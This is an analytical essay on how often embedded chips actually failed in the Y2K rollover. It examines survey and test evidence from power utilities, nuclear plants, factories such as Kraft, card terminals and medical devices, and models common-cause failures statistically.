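The utilities were also reporting on themselves. The Senate committee compared this to letting students grade their own tests, and thought NERC's early data did not support the optimistic tone of its summary. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, wrote in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) that it had not validated the survey data. It still saw significant risks in April 1999, partly because 46% of the bulk power organisations expected to miss the industry's June deadline. But GAO was worried about the timetable, and did not report a higher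 fault rate than NERC's.

Live tests gave better evidence than questionnaires. Barton, writing in the NZ Herald, describes one at United Networks, a New Zealand power company. While the network was in use, technicians rolled forward the date on the supervisory system that monitored many of the company's substations, and the supply continued as normal. Staff were ready to operate the switches by hand if the system failed. The test covered only one company's system, but it was at the level of equipment that GAO considered most exposed, and it showed whether customers would still have power.

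### Nuclear plants

By January 1999 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had audited 12 Y2K programmes, which covered 42 of the country's 103 operating nuclear plants, according to GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999). William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, told senators that it had picked plants of various ages, designs and locations, so the sample was not random (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Senate Hearing 106-44*, 1999). Inspectors then reviewed all 103 plants, and in September the NRC (1999) reported that no Y2K problem affected the systems needed to shut a plant down safely.

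This is a much narrower measure than NERC's. A plant could have dozens of date faults and still pass if none interfered with a safe shutdown. Old equipment also explains much of the result. Travers said that most plants had analog protection systems, which use continuous electrical signals and have no program that could mishandle a date. An NRC (1997) staff paper reported that the makers of the digital systems had confirmed that these did not need dates to start a safety function. The four conditions for a harmful date fault were therefore not all met, and an engineer would have predicted the inspectors' result from the design.

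Date faults did turn up elsewhere in the plants. Greta Joy Dicus, who chaired the NRC, testified that some safety-related devices had wrong dates in their printouts, logs or displays, IndustryWeek reported. GAO may have meant these faults when it testified that the plants had "resolved" problems that could affect safe shutdown, which suggests that there had been some. The Senate committee listed problems in process control, feedwater monitoring, refuelling, turbine control and building access. It did not expect them to endanger a plant, but thought they could seriously disrupt electricity production. On 1 July 1999, the NRC counted 35 plants that still had work to do on such systems, and it later confirmed that all of them had finished.

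### Chemicals, oil and gas, and water

A hidden fault was perhaps most frightening in a chemical plant. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the same Senate hearing that 85 million Americans lived, worked or played within five miles of one of the country's 66,000 sites handling hazardous chemicals. The Board had asked industry, equipment makers, insurers and unions what they knew, and nobody had reported a chip or software failure that could cause a catastrophic accident by itself.

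Poje acknowledged that the Board did not know what several failures at once might do, or a control failure during a power cut. The Board also called the position of small and medium-sized firms "indeterminate". The firms that had done the work and reported it were probably the better-prepared ones. A fault that only stopped production would not have counted as "catastrophic by itself". The Board's finding suggests that one bad chip was unlikely to start a disaster at a large, well-run plant, but it gives no fault rate for the industry.

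The oil and gas surveys measured progress on Y2K work. In September 1998 the federal energy regulator found that the industry was still inventorying and assessing most of its critical systems. The Senate committee concluded that companies would probably not finish their repairs in time, but it had no count of faulty devices from which to estimate the damage.

At North Shore's waste-water plant, Gunn checked the chips that monitored and controlled sludge reactors, sedimentation tanks and de-watering equipment. Most were no threat, because the equipment did not use their date functions. He replaced every chip that showed any sign of date dependency, and said that those might have caused problems "but you can never be sure". Once he had replaced a chip, he had no reason to find out whether it would have failed. The plant therefore provides no failure rate, and counting his replacements would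 have overstated the number of faults.

### Kraft's 832 controllers

The most useful count comes from the food company Kraft, because it includes the number of units tested. Kraft tested 832 PLCs in its manufacturing systems, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's 1999 report, which Thomas quotes. About 10% of them, 83 units, had a date-related function, and 4% of those 83 had problems working with dates in 2000. That must mean 3 units, since 3 out of 83 is 3.6% and 4 out of 83 would be nearly 5%. The faulty share of all the PLCs tested was therefore 3 out of 832, or about 0.4%.

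With only three faults, chance could have shifted the observed rate considerably. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the sample, is roughly 0.1 to 1% for 3 in 832 and 1 to 10% for 3 in 83. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the controllers as independent. If the three faulty units ran copies of the same program, Kraft had found only one distinct fault.

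Kraft's result is still precise enough to test the forecasts. At the House committee's rate of 2 to 5%, Kraft should have found between 17 and 42 faulty controllers. At the 0.001% that the Senate committee later published, the expected number was 0.008, and the chance of finding three or more was about one in ten million. The House rate is several times too high for PLCs in a food factory, and the Senate rate can only apply to much simpler chips.

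The Center found the faults in a subtraction routine and said they included some leap-day problems. Schneider had warned its customers about subtraction, so the faults may well have been in programs that Kraft's own engineers or contractors wrote, although the Center does not say whose code it was. If so, a supplier's certificate would not have caught them.

Three faulty units were also enough to worry Kraft. It classed all its PLCs as critical to quality and safety because it has to stop any process it cannot monitor and destroy food if it does not know how long the food was cooked. The same Center report puts one of the smelters in the wrong country, so its details deserve some caution, but the Kraft figures are at least consistent with one another.

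Other evidence from factories pointed to systems above the level of the small controllers. The packagers in Packaging World's survey named PC-based controllers as the source of their Y2K problems 33% of the time. One maker of controls told the magazine that its product would work fine but would display the year as 00. Capers Jones, who chaired the consultancy Software Productivity Research, described a worse case to IndustryWeek, in which a drug company lost products without any machine breaking down. One machine stamped 00 on new products, and machines further down the line read the date as expired and discarded the products. Jones did not name the company, so the story is hard to check.

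### Lifts, lights and locks

John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said in an interview that people had assumed two or three years earlier that lifts were at risk, but "after about a year of testing" they turned out not to have a problem (*What Happened to Y2K?*, Office of International Information Programs, 2000). He did not say how many lifts were tested or who tested them, so his statement can't be used to calculate a fault rate. It does support Turley's doubt that lifts would stop.

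Traffic lights gave a similar result. Auckland's council found that the controllers in its individual lights did not depend on the date. It was less sure of SCATS, the supervisory system that coordinates them. In November 1999 it set the SCATS clock back to November 1970, even though the system had passed its test. The clock would then roll over into 1971, which the NZ Herald called "the same calendar year as 2000". But 1971 began on a Friday and was not a leap year. The matching year is 1972, which, like 2000, began on a Saturday and had a 29 February. Either the newspaper got the year wrong, or the council set the clock to a year with the wrong weekdays.

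Koskinen explained the problem with airport runway lights in the same way. The chips in the lights did not depend on the date, but they fed a control system that set the lights' cycles, and that system did. In buildings, too, the trouble tended to be in the systems that ran the equipment. In June 1998 the construction firm Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings that heating, ventilation and intruder alarms might fail, because microprocessors used dates to switch machinery on and off. At London's Millennium Dome, staff tested the system by setting its clock to 23.55 on 31 December 1999. When the clock reached midnight, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. Thomas heard this from the head of the Dome's Y2K project.

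### The serious finds

Some tests found faults that would have done real harm. Thomas lists several, and his endnotes show how well attested each one is.

| Find | Reported effect | Thomas's source |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysler's Sterling Heights assembly plant, mid-1997 | With the plant's clocks at 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out and the time clocks stopped working | The Y2K Cooperation Center, quoting Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton |
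| A Swedish nuclear reactor, mid-1998 | The reactor's computers could not recognise 1 January 2000 and shut the reactor down | A private web page |
| BP Exploration's oil platforms | An error would have caused "significant disruption" | The consultants who found it, who worked for Thomas |
| The British Army's Rapier anti-aircraft missile | A fault in the field equipment that activates the missiles would have made the system inoperable | *The Times*, 9 December 1998 |
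| Ships, as found by the US Coast Guard | Errors would have caused loss of steering and failure of fire detection | The same private web page |

The Rapier fault is the hardest to dismiss. The Ministry of Defence admitted it, with no obvious reason to do so if it was trivial, and the equipment would have failed at its only job. Eaton was also in a position to know about the faults at Chrysler. He said that the company "got a lot of surprises", but the two he described were in an access system and a payroll clock, which both have to work with dates. The passage that Thomas quotes does not mention any production machine that failed.

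The other three are weaker. Thomas names neither the Swedish utility nor the reactor, and a private web page is poor evidence for such a striking claim. The American inspections do not rule it out, since a reactor with computer-based controls could behave differently from one with analog protection, but the claim remains unconfirmed without a named plant or a report from the operator. The account of BP's error is nearly first-hand, and BP reportedly told the consultants that finding it justified the whole Y2K programme. But the consultants had sold BP that work, and Thomas does not say what the error was or which equipment it affected.

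These cases can't provide a failure rate, because people remembered and repeated them for being unusual. But at least the Rapier and Chrysler cases show that testers found functional failures, not just wrong dates on printouts. An owner who relied on an average rate of 0.4% and skipped the tests could have missed such a failure.

### Card terminals, which have to read dates

A card terminal meets all four conditions for a harmful date fault, because it compares a card's expiry year with the current year and the result determines whether the customer can pay. If the fault rate depends mainly on what a device does with dates, it should be much higher for card terminals than for PLCs.

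In January 1997 Visa said that 90% of terminals accepted cards with an expiry year of 00, according to a report in *The Times* that Thomas quotes. The other 10% treated a card issued in 1997 and expiring in 2000 as an error. Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide, about 40,000 of them in Britain, could not handle the new cards. It asked its member banks to stop issuing them temporarily and prepared to fine banks that did not correct their terminals.

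The terminals' 10% error rate is more than 25 times Kraft's rate for all PLCs, and every error was a functional failure, because the terminal rejected a valid card. Kraft's 4% rate for PLCs with a date function is much closer. It is based on only three faults, so the underlying rate could be the same as the terminals'. Most of the difference between the two populations therefore comes from the nine in ten PLCs that did not use dates.

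Office systems were worse. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its "intelligent systems" and estimated that about 60% would have stopped without repair. He mentioned unpaid benefits and payroll as consequences, so the county was probably counting mostly software that routinely calculates with dates.

Card terminals also failed early, because they had to process dates in 2000 as soon as banks issued cards that expired that year. This gave Visa about three years to find the faulty ones. In normal use, a controller that reads only the current date would not show a year-2000 fault until 2000 arrived.

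### How plants shared their results

The fifth premise of the argument for mass failure was that nobody could find and replace the faulty chips in time. This depends, more or less, on every owner having to search alone and from scratch. But a date fault in a mass-produced device is a fault in its design, so the work of finding it grows with the number of designs, not the number of devices. A utility with a thousand terminal units of five designs needs only five analyses, if the units of each design really are identical. Other utilities with the same units can then use those analyses.

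Koskinen thought that countries and companies that started late caught up by learning from others, for example that they did not need to worry much about lifts. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure that listed the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them. A plant that used none of the listed systems was "probably in pretty good shape". Koskinen said that chemical plants turned out to have relatively few critical systems, so a manager with the brochure could begin with a short list instead of a complete inventory.

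Other industries had begun sharing earlier. In its *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Testimony on Year 2000 Readiness* (1998), the NRC encouraged plant operators to share what they found, and the operators worked from common guidance written by their trade body. More than a hundred companies, together supplying over 74% of the electricity used in North America, took part in the Electric Power Research Institute's programme on embedded systems. Jack Sanders, who ran the Y2K project at Fina Oil & Chemical, told IndustryWeek that his company had started late and that competitors in the American Petroleum Institute were helping it catch up. "Competitive issues really disappear," he said, when everyone is trying to keep the supply chain from collapsing.

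The Senate committee had a different impression in February 1999, when it wrote that cooperation of this kind "has not been forthcoming" because companies feared lawsuits and losing a competitive advantage. Congress had already passed a law giving some protection to Y2K statements made in good faith. Both accounts may be right, since engineers could exchange test results inside a trade association while their companies told the public and the Senate very little. Koskinen was also speaking after the rollover, when it was easier to be generous about how well people had worked together.

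Sharing was least helpful where equipment differed from plant to plant. A brochure could list a control system, but it could not cover a subtraction in a factory's own ladder logic, and Poje's small chemical firms may not have known that there was anything to look up. Even well-known faults were sometimes missed. Late in December 1999, almost three years after Visa's announcement, card machines made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC, some of them new, began rejecting cards across Britain. Processing a payment involved checking four working days ahead, so the machines had to handle dates in 2000 while it was still 1999. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

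## What tests found in medical devices

Hospitals used embedded systems as much as factories did, and a functional failure in a hospital could kill a patient. In September 1998 a U.S. House subcommittee heard concerns that a single critical device with a date fault could injure or kill someone. Press reports warned about defibrillators, which correct a dangerous heart rhythm with an electric shock, and people also worried about pacemakers, infusion pumps and patient monitors. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote that health care lagged well behind other sectors. It cited a Gartner report that 64% of hospitals, mostly smaller ones, had no plans to test their Y2K repairs.

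### Dates for records and dates for treatment

Most of these devices can do their main job without using the year. A pacemaker times heartbeats in fractions of a second, and an infusion pump delivers a set volume of a drug per hour. A defibrillator may print the date on its record of a shock, but the strength of the shock doesn't depend on it. A wrong year would therefore normally affect the record but not the treatment. Manufacturers' reports to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American veterans, were consistent with this. GAO reviewed the VHA's work in 1998 and found that most of the reported faults were wrong displays of the date or time, which staff could work around.

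A wrong record can still do harm if someone bases treatment on it. Joel Willemssen, who led GAO's work on medical equipment, gave the calculation of blood sugar levels as an example, according to California Healthline's *Y2K*. A glucose meter can measure blood sugar correctly whatever the year. But if a program sorts the readings by a two-digit year, those from January 2000 come before those from December 1999, and a doctor who adjusts insulin by the "latest" reading will use an old one.

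GAO's most serious example was a computer that plans radiation therapy and could miscalculate the dose. Here the date can be part of the treatment itself. Some machines treat tumours with radiation from cobalt-60, which loses half its strength every 5.27 years. A planning program can estimate the present strength from an earlier measurement:

strength now = measured strength × 2^(−years since measurement ÷ 5.27)

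If staff measured the source in January 1999, its true strength a year later is 88% of that measurement. A program that subtracts two-digit years gets 00 − 99 = −99 years, calculates that the source has become about 450,000 times stronger, and sets an exposure far too short to do any good. If the programmer dropped the minus sign, the program calculates that the source is almost dead and lengthens a two-minute exposure to about a year and a half. A technician would surely notice either mistake. A missed leap day changes the calculated strength by less than 0.04%, which is harmless. Errors between these extremes are the ones to worry about. If the computer's clock had fallen back to January 1980, the program would overestimate the strength about 14 times and cut the two minutes to nine seconds, which a busy technician might conceivably accept.

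### What "high risk" meant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, did not plan to test them itself. It asked manufacturers for information and published their answers in an online database, the Federal Y2K Biomedical Equipment Clearinghouse. The FDA told Congress in April 1999 that the database had separate categories for products that were compliant, did not use a date, or had a date-related problem. The agency thought some 2,300 of about 16,000 manufacturers could make equipment that Y2K might affect.

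The most alarming figure in the press, 4,053 products from 214 manufacturers, was GAO's count of non-compliant products of every kind. Nextgov's *FDA: Thousands of health devices not Y2K-ready* (1999) wrongly reported that the FDA had identified these products as non-compliant and considered them potentially high-risk. The reporter had taken the figure from Willemssen's testimony, which a House committee had posted on its website under the name of Thomas Shope, an FDA official. Nextgov's corrected version, *Thousands of health devices not Y2K-ready* (1999), attributes the count to GAO, but the NZ Herald repeated the mistake, telling readers that an FDA study had identified 4,053 "high Y2K risk" products. California Healthline had made the opposite mistake in June, when it credited GAO with the FDA's list of high-risk devices.

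That list contained types of device, not individual products. The FDA defined them in *Computer-Controlled Potentially High Risk Medical Devices* (1999) as the types that could have the most serious consequences for the patient if a date problem made them fail. They included equipment that treats patients directly or monitors their vital signs, according to *FDA releases Y2K list of critical medical devices* (1999). Among them were infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines, and *FDA's List of Potentially High-risk Medical Devices* (1999) also names glucose test systems and breathing monitors.

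"High risk" therefore described how much harm a failure would do, not how likely it was. *FDA publishes checklist of Y2K high-risk devices* quotes the agency as saying that a type's inclusion did not mean that all such devices had a date fault, or that those with one necessarily endangered patients. William Hubbard, a senior FDA official, testified in October 1999 that the list covered 90 types of device from 803 manufacturers. A contractor contacted these firms and found that about 60% had no computerised devices, which leaves around 320 that did.

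Neither Nextgov nor Hubbard gave a figure for how many of the 4,053 products could have hurt a patient. The products included heart-lung bypass consoles, defibrillators and incubators for newborn babies. But any date fault made a product non-compliant, and Willemssen said the effects could range from a badly formatted printout to incorrect operation that put patients at risk. Hubbard said the FDA still had to review manufacturers' information to identify which manufacturers had non-compliant high-risk devices that posed a significant risk to patients.

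### How many products were non-compliant

GAO had made an earlier count from manufacturers' websites. In June 1999 it found about 4,445 products that their makers considered non-compliant, or 12.5% of the total, according to *Multiply number of noncompliant items by 5* (1999). The makers had reported only 897 to the FDA's database. They hadn't necessarily hidden the rest, because 427 firms had referred the database's users to their websites, where GAO found the products.

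The 12.5% rate is several times the 2 to 5% that the House committee had given for chips, and more than four times NERC's figure for critical components in electric power. If this rate is right, the forecasters underestimated non-compliance in medical equipment. But it is a share of the products that manufacturers listed, not of the machines in hospitals, so it depends on how they listed them. The FDA accepted a general statement that all of a firm's products were free of date problems, so many compliant products may never have been listed by name. GAO complained about one manufacturer that listed 65,000 products on its website. The June total was only about 35,600 products (4,445 ÷ 0.125), so it can't have included all of these. Adding 65,000 compliant products to that total would have lowered the rate to 4.4%.

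The VHA also depended on answers from manufacturers, who did not always reply. In its 1998 report, GAO called the response rate to the FDA's own requests disappointing. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), a testimony on the Department of Veterans Affairs, criticised the VHA for not reviewing test results for equipment used in critical care and life support. Monthly reports from the VHA's medical facilities were also inaccurate. The VHA's experience is therefore better evidence of what manufacturers claimed than of how the equipment behaved.

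Several hospital engineers told GAO that their own tests had found faults in equipment that manufacturers had certified as compliant, including a cardiac catheterisation unit, an ultrasound machine and a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. The faults were display problems, and none was in critical-care or life-support equipment. Relias Media's *FDA planning Year 2000 audit of selected medical devices* described GAO's charge more strongly, saying that devices "malfunctioned" when hospitals advanced the date, which could easily have led readers to think the machines had stopped working.

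Partly in response to GAO, the FDA had its contractor visit 80 randomly chosen manufacturers of potentially high-risk devices and review their records. The contractor had completed the visits by mid-October, and Hubbard said that the FDA had found no serious Y2K problem in the reports it had evaluated so far. A second GAO testimony that month, also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), reported little concern at most sites but a high level of concern in two areas at one site, which the FDA was still investigating. The reviewers checked how firms had tested their devices but did not retest them, and firms could decline to take part.

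### Auckland's 14,000 items

The largest reported check by a hospital service was at Auckland Healthcare, which ran the public hospitals in Auckland, New Zealand. Michael De Coursey was responsible for the compliance of 14,000 items of biomedical equipment there. From the middle of 1998, his clinical engineers checked the equipment one type at a time and obtained statements from manufacturers. De Coursey told the NZ Herald that most of the tests were straightforward. The main difficulties were that there were so many items and that many of them kept moving around the hospital. He had found no item that threatened a patient's health, and said that the tests had not confirmed the reports about defibrillators.

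Some of the equipment was non-compliant. In the last month before the rollover, staff put luminescent labels on these items describing the problem and what to do about it, which was usually just to reset the date. The Herald does not report how many items were labelled, so Auckland's rate of non-compliance can't be compared with GAO's 12.5%.

Finding no dangerous devices limits how high the underlying rate could be, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. If a share p of all devices is dangerous and engineers test n independent ones, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The upper 95% bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 14,000 devices, the bound is about 0.02%.

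However, a hospital's devices are not independent, just as Kraft's controllers were not. Auckland presumably owned many copies of the same infusion pump, and if one passes, an identical one will pass too, so testing the second adds almost no information. In the extreme case, where all copies of a model behave alike, n should be the number of models. The Herald does not give that number, but the bound is easy to calculate for several possible values.

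| Models among the 14,000 items | Average copies of each | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1,400 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 700 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 140 | 100 | 2% |

The correct bound lies somewhere between the first row and the row for the real number of models, because copies do not always behave alike. The Senate committee had warned that a manufacturer might put different chips in devices with the same model number. Statisticians allow for partial similarity by dividing the number of items by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of copies per model and ρ runs from 0 for unrelated copies to 1 for identical ones. With 20 copies per model and ρ at 0.5, the 14,000 items count as about 1,330 independent ones, and the bound is 0.23%, about ten times weaker than the simple figure.

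The calculation also assumes that the tests would have caught every dangerous fault. If they caught only 80%, the bound rises by a quarter. Auckland's stock was not a random sample of the world's medical equipment, so a hospital with older machines or different suppliers could have been worse off. The bound matters much less for Auckland's own patients, because the engineers had checked the equipment in those hospitals.

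By contrast, the FDA visited a random but small sample of manufacturers. If the one doubtful site was harmless, then none of the 80 manufacturers had serious problems. This would give an upper bound of 3.75% on the share of firms with such problems, or about 12 of the roughly 320 firms that made computerised devices of the listed types. The visits were therefore reassuring about the industry in general, but they could not rule out a few dangerous products.

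### After the rollover

Some medical devices went wrong in January 2000. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed "a variety of biomedical device glitches" among the events outside the United States. It said none of the computer problems reported anywhere had caused serious disruption. Accounts of a failed X-ray machine in Norway and failed dialysis machines in Egypt remain unconfirmed. Britain's most serious medical case, the wrong Down's syndrome test results, came from laboratory software, not a bedside device.

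Official reports almost certainly missed some failures. Norway and Britain were among 32 countries that reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The Senate committee said that countries and companies had no incentive to publicise a problem they could simply fix. A hospital that reset the date on a monitor would have had little reason to tell anyone. An injury to a patient would have been harder to hide, so the lack of reported injuries is more reliable evidence than the lack of reported glitches.

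In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) wrote that its concerns about medical devices had "proved accurate". A few weeks before the rollover, De Coursey had told the Herald that people had overestimated the danger from embedded chips. Both statements could be right if the Center had expected only the scattered faults that devices did show. But the Center was judging its own forecasts, and the summary of its report lists no failed devices or harmed patients. De Coursey was addressing a more specific fear, that equipment such as defibrillators would fail when patients needed it, and he had test results from 14,000 items to counter it. The evidence supports him on that point, although hospitals and manufacturers had by then spent well over a year finding and correcting faults.

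## When a wrong date stops a machine

Most of the faults that testers found in hospitals and plants were wrong dates in displays and records. People who predicted mass failure assumed that a faulty chip would stop its machine and that machines would stop together, backups included. The first assumption is wrong for most equipment, because an error has to pass through several steps before it affects the machine's work. The second is right for identical backups but much weaker for machines in different places.

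### From the clock to the power station

ABB gave a detailed account of how a wrong date could shut down a power station. One of its examples was a device that monitors the vibration of a rotating machine, such as a turbine. The device doesn't need a date to measure vibration, but it often attaches one to each reading. The path from there to a power cut has five steps:

1. The monitor measures the vibration correctly but stamps the reading with the wrong year.
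2. The station's control system misreads or rejects the stamp.
3. The operator's screen shows the signal as invalid.
4. The signal matters for safety, so the operator shuts the station down.
5. Other stations can't replace the lost output, and customers lose power.

An engineer who tested only the monitor would see a correct reading with the wrong year and might reasonably call the error a nuisance. But the turbine would stop because its operator could no longer tell whether it was safe to run.

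Kopp used Lusser's product law, a rule from reliability theory, to explain how a date goes wrong. Under this law, if a system works only when every part works, its chance of working is the product of the chances for each part. Kopp applied the law to the five layers that handle a date, from the clock chip up to the application. If each layer has a 99% chance of handling the year correctly, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so about one device in 20 gets a wrong date.

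A power cut is less likely because steps 2 to 5 must all follow the wrong date. If each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, the same multiplication would give one power cut for every 16 wrong dates. These probabilities are invented, but they show how date faults can be fairly common while stopped machines are rare.

### What can interrupt the path

The simplest reason a wrong date may not stop a machine is that nothing in the machine acts on the date. According to ABB, power grids balance supply and demand through control loops that respond to the frequency of the current. Most of these loops use no digital technology, and those that do normally contain no date. Digital relays, which disconnect faulty lines, were nearly all Y2K compliant because their designers had left out unnecessary functions.

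The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had described embedded chips as a greater concern for the power industry than corrupted data in its accounting and administrative programs. ABB found some of the most serious faults in the operators' stations, workstations bought from computer makers. ABB had some incentive to blame other firms' equipment, but its explanation of why the relays were safe follows from what relays do.

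An error in the time can do direct harm when the time controls the process. Neumann describes a German steel producer that set its computer clocks by a radio time signal. When summer time began in 1993, the signal jumped from 1:59 to 3:00 in one minute, and molten ingots cooled for an hour less than intended. A failure in record-keeping can also stop a plant. ABB pointed out that regulations may forbid a plant from running without certain records or environmental measurements, and Kraft had a similar rule about cooking times.

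A restart can also end the trouble. At midnight on 28 February 1999, all the editorial PCs at the *New Zealand Herald* locked up together. Barton reports that they showed the nonexistent date Monday 29 February 1999. Technicians restarted them and set the date by hand. Many embedded systems can restart automatically, using a circuit that Berger calls a watchdog timer. The timer monitors the system and, if it detects a fault, forces the system to shut down or return to a known condition.

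Restarting works if the program fails only when the year changes, but a program that fails whenever it reads 00 will fail again after each restart. ABB found that some older computers could not start up after 2000. An earlier article in its technical journal, ABB Review (1998), suggested that it might be safest for some plants to shut down for the rollover and restart in January. But the article also reported several Y2K tests in which the restart had failed, so a plant that shut down without having rehearsed the restart could have turned a harmless date fault into a long stoppage.

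Operators can also take over from a faulty controller if they have time. ABB classified a power station's equipment by how much time staff would have to correct a problem before it put operation at risk. They would have less than an hour for the steam turbine, less than a day for exhaust-gas analysis and less than a month for the laboratory. Staff could therefore deal with many faults during an ordinary working week, but not with a fault in the turbine controls.

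Manual operation may keep a plant running only at reduced output. The CFO's *Ready or not here it comes* (2000) describes a petrochemical plant whose control system had a fault at the rollover to 2000 with no known workaround. Staff had to run the plant from one station, which reduced production and reliability, and the article called the consequences "near catastrophic". In another case, a PLC would stop production unless engineers could repair or replace it, and they were considering full manual operation as a temporary measure.

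### The runway lights

The supervisory system may also fail without stopping the process it supervises. In an interview with the Office of International Information Programs, John Koskinen gave the example of runway lights, where only the control system used the date.

Suppose an airport has 1,000 lights and one control system, and only the control system has a date fault. An engineer who tests every light will find nothing wrong, and a forecaster who multiplies the number of lights by a failure rate will predict faults that don't exist. Both will miss the one fault that could disturb all 1,000 lights. But this fault is easier to repair than faults in the lights would be. Koskinen said once engineers had found the control panels, they needed only to check or update them.

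Without the control system, the runway can remain open if the lights stay as they were or staff can switch them by hand. If the lights go out, the runway may have to close at night. Koskinen did not say which would have happened.

ABB described a similar problem on the electricity grid, where a control centre tells each power station how much to produce. If the connection fails, the station keeps following its last instruction. This does no harm at first, but as demand changes, the station's output can match it so poorly that the grid approaches a critical state.

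Auckland's traffic lights could work without SCATS, the system that coordinated them, so the city's council planned to use SCATS only to log faults on the night of the rollover, according to the NZ Herald. If SCATS failed, traffic might flow less smoothly, but the lights would still work.

### When the backup has the same fault

The International Y2K Cooperation Center gave the strongest warning, which Thomas quotes, that programmable logic controllers (PLCs) with a date fault tend to fail catastrophically and that their backups fail too. A PLC that handled another system's inputs and outputs could also make machinery behave erratically instead of stopping it. The Center expected "catastrophic shutdowns or uncontrolled operation of equipment" if owners left many of the faulty devices unrepaired.

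The smelter shutdowns show that a date calculation can stop a whole plant. But the Center was describing what happens to a PLC that has a serious fault, and Kraft had found date problems of any kind in only 3 of 832 PLCs. ABB also worried about PLCs, because their programs contained many timing functions and were often poorly documented. Its typical remedy was to move the PLCs' functions into the plant's main control system, a product ABB sold.

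The warning about backups was correct, as the earlier calculation for three controllers showed. In a plant with two controllers, either of which can run it alone, each might have a chance p, say 0.001, of failing at the rollover. The chance of losing both is p², or one in a million, if they fail independently, but p, or one in a thousand, if they share the fault.

Many real pairs are somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often assume that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a shared cause and the rest are independent:

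chance of losing both ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 10%, the chance that both controllers fail is about one in 10,000. This is 100 times the chance for independent controllers, even though nine failures in ten are still independent. β may be low for worn-out parts, but it is close to 1 for a date fault in two copies of the same program.

### The same average with a wider spread

Faults shared by controllers within a plant have a different effect from faults shared between plants. Suppose 1,000 plants have two controllers each, every controller has a 0.001 chance of failing, and a plant stops only if both fail. If the controllers in each pair fail independently, the expected number of stopped plants is 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.001. If each pair shares its faults, it is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. Sharing faults within a plant therefore raises the average number of stopped plants.

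Sharing designs between plants changes how the failures are grouped but leaves this average of 1 unchanged. The table assumes that each plant's two controllers are identical and that each design has a 0.001 chance of containing a fault that stops every plant using it.

| Designs among the 1,000 plants | Expected number of stopped plants | Standard deviation | Chance that no plant stops | Chance that 50 or more stop |
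|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs, one plant each | 1 | 1.0 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 20 designs, 50 plants each | 1 | 7.1 | 98% | 2% |
| One design in every plant | 1 | 31.6 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the plants use 1,000 separate designs, probably only a few will stop that night, or none. If they all share one design, there is a 99.9% chance that none will stop and a 0.1% chance that all of them will. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who wants to know how many plants could stop at once also needs to know how many use each design.

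Repair crews are limited, so fifty plants that stop in one night are much harder to deal with than fifty that stop over a year. ABB noted that utilities keep enough crews on standby for local emergencies, but not normally for several in different areas at once.

However, a widely shared fault is also more likely to be found in advance. Suppose each owner has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault and would tell the others if they did. With one owner, the chance that the fault stays hidden is 90%. With 50 owners, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, assuming their tests are independent. If all 50 follow the same instructions and stop testing soon after midnight on 1 January, they will all miss the same leap-day fault.

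### Several failures on one grid

A few separate failures in a power grid can lead to a large one. ABB gave the example of a July 1996 blackout in the western United States. A tree caused a short circuit on a high-voltage line, and another line failed at nearly the same time for unrelated reasons. The grid was already heavily loaded, and the failures that followed cut off about two million customers. ABB feared that date faults could produce such coincidences in many areas at once.

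ABB recommended simulating what happens when power stations trip, or disconnect from the grid. When a station trips, the grid's frequency falls and other stations raise their output. The resulting oscillation either dies out within seconds or grows until protective relays disconnect more stations. ABB proposed testing, for example, what would happen if 10% of the power stations with digital controls tripped over a day.

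NERC also gave utilities assumptions for their contingency plans. GAO reported that a probable scenario might include the loss of 10 to 15% of generation, the loss of telephone and data lines, and a partial loss of supervisory systems. The worst credible case was an area blackout. Utilities could use these scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but neither was a count of faults that testers had found. ABB advised utilities to generate more power close to customers and to keep more spare capacity running, which would help regardless of what had caused the stations to trip.

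### Why the clocks did not all reach midnight together

Because of time zones, the rollover took about a day to go around the world. Midnight in New Zealand came 18 hours before midnight in New York, so American engineers could watch what happened to similar equipment elsewhere. The smelter fault had occurred in Tasmania two hours after New Zealand, which was probably too little warning to prevent the second shutdown. Engineers got no such warning from equipment in their own time zone, or from equipment that used Greenwich time everywhere.

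Inaccurate clocks spread the failures over a longer period. ABB noted that the independent clocks in some devices could drift. A clock that gains one second a day is half an hour fast after five years. The difference could be much larger if nobody ever set the clock. A device that left the factory in 1995 and began counting from January 1980 would not reach 2000 until 2015. But many control systems set their clocks by a radio signal, which removed this accidental protection. If a date fault broke that connection, the system would run on its own time and might have trouble communicating with other systems much later.

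The variety of equipment also helped. ABB Review mentions two seemingly identical electronic balances, only one of which had a Y2K problem. Modern control systems combined several hundred complex products, each with its own versions of hardware and software. This variety made inspection slow, because a result for one device might not apply to the next. But it also weakened the case for mass failure, because fewer devices would share any particular fault and they were less likely to all fail together.

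Owners could also put off the rollover by setting a clock back, as Auckland did when it moved SCATS to November 1970. The clock would then reach 2000 at the end of 2028 unless someone changed it first.

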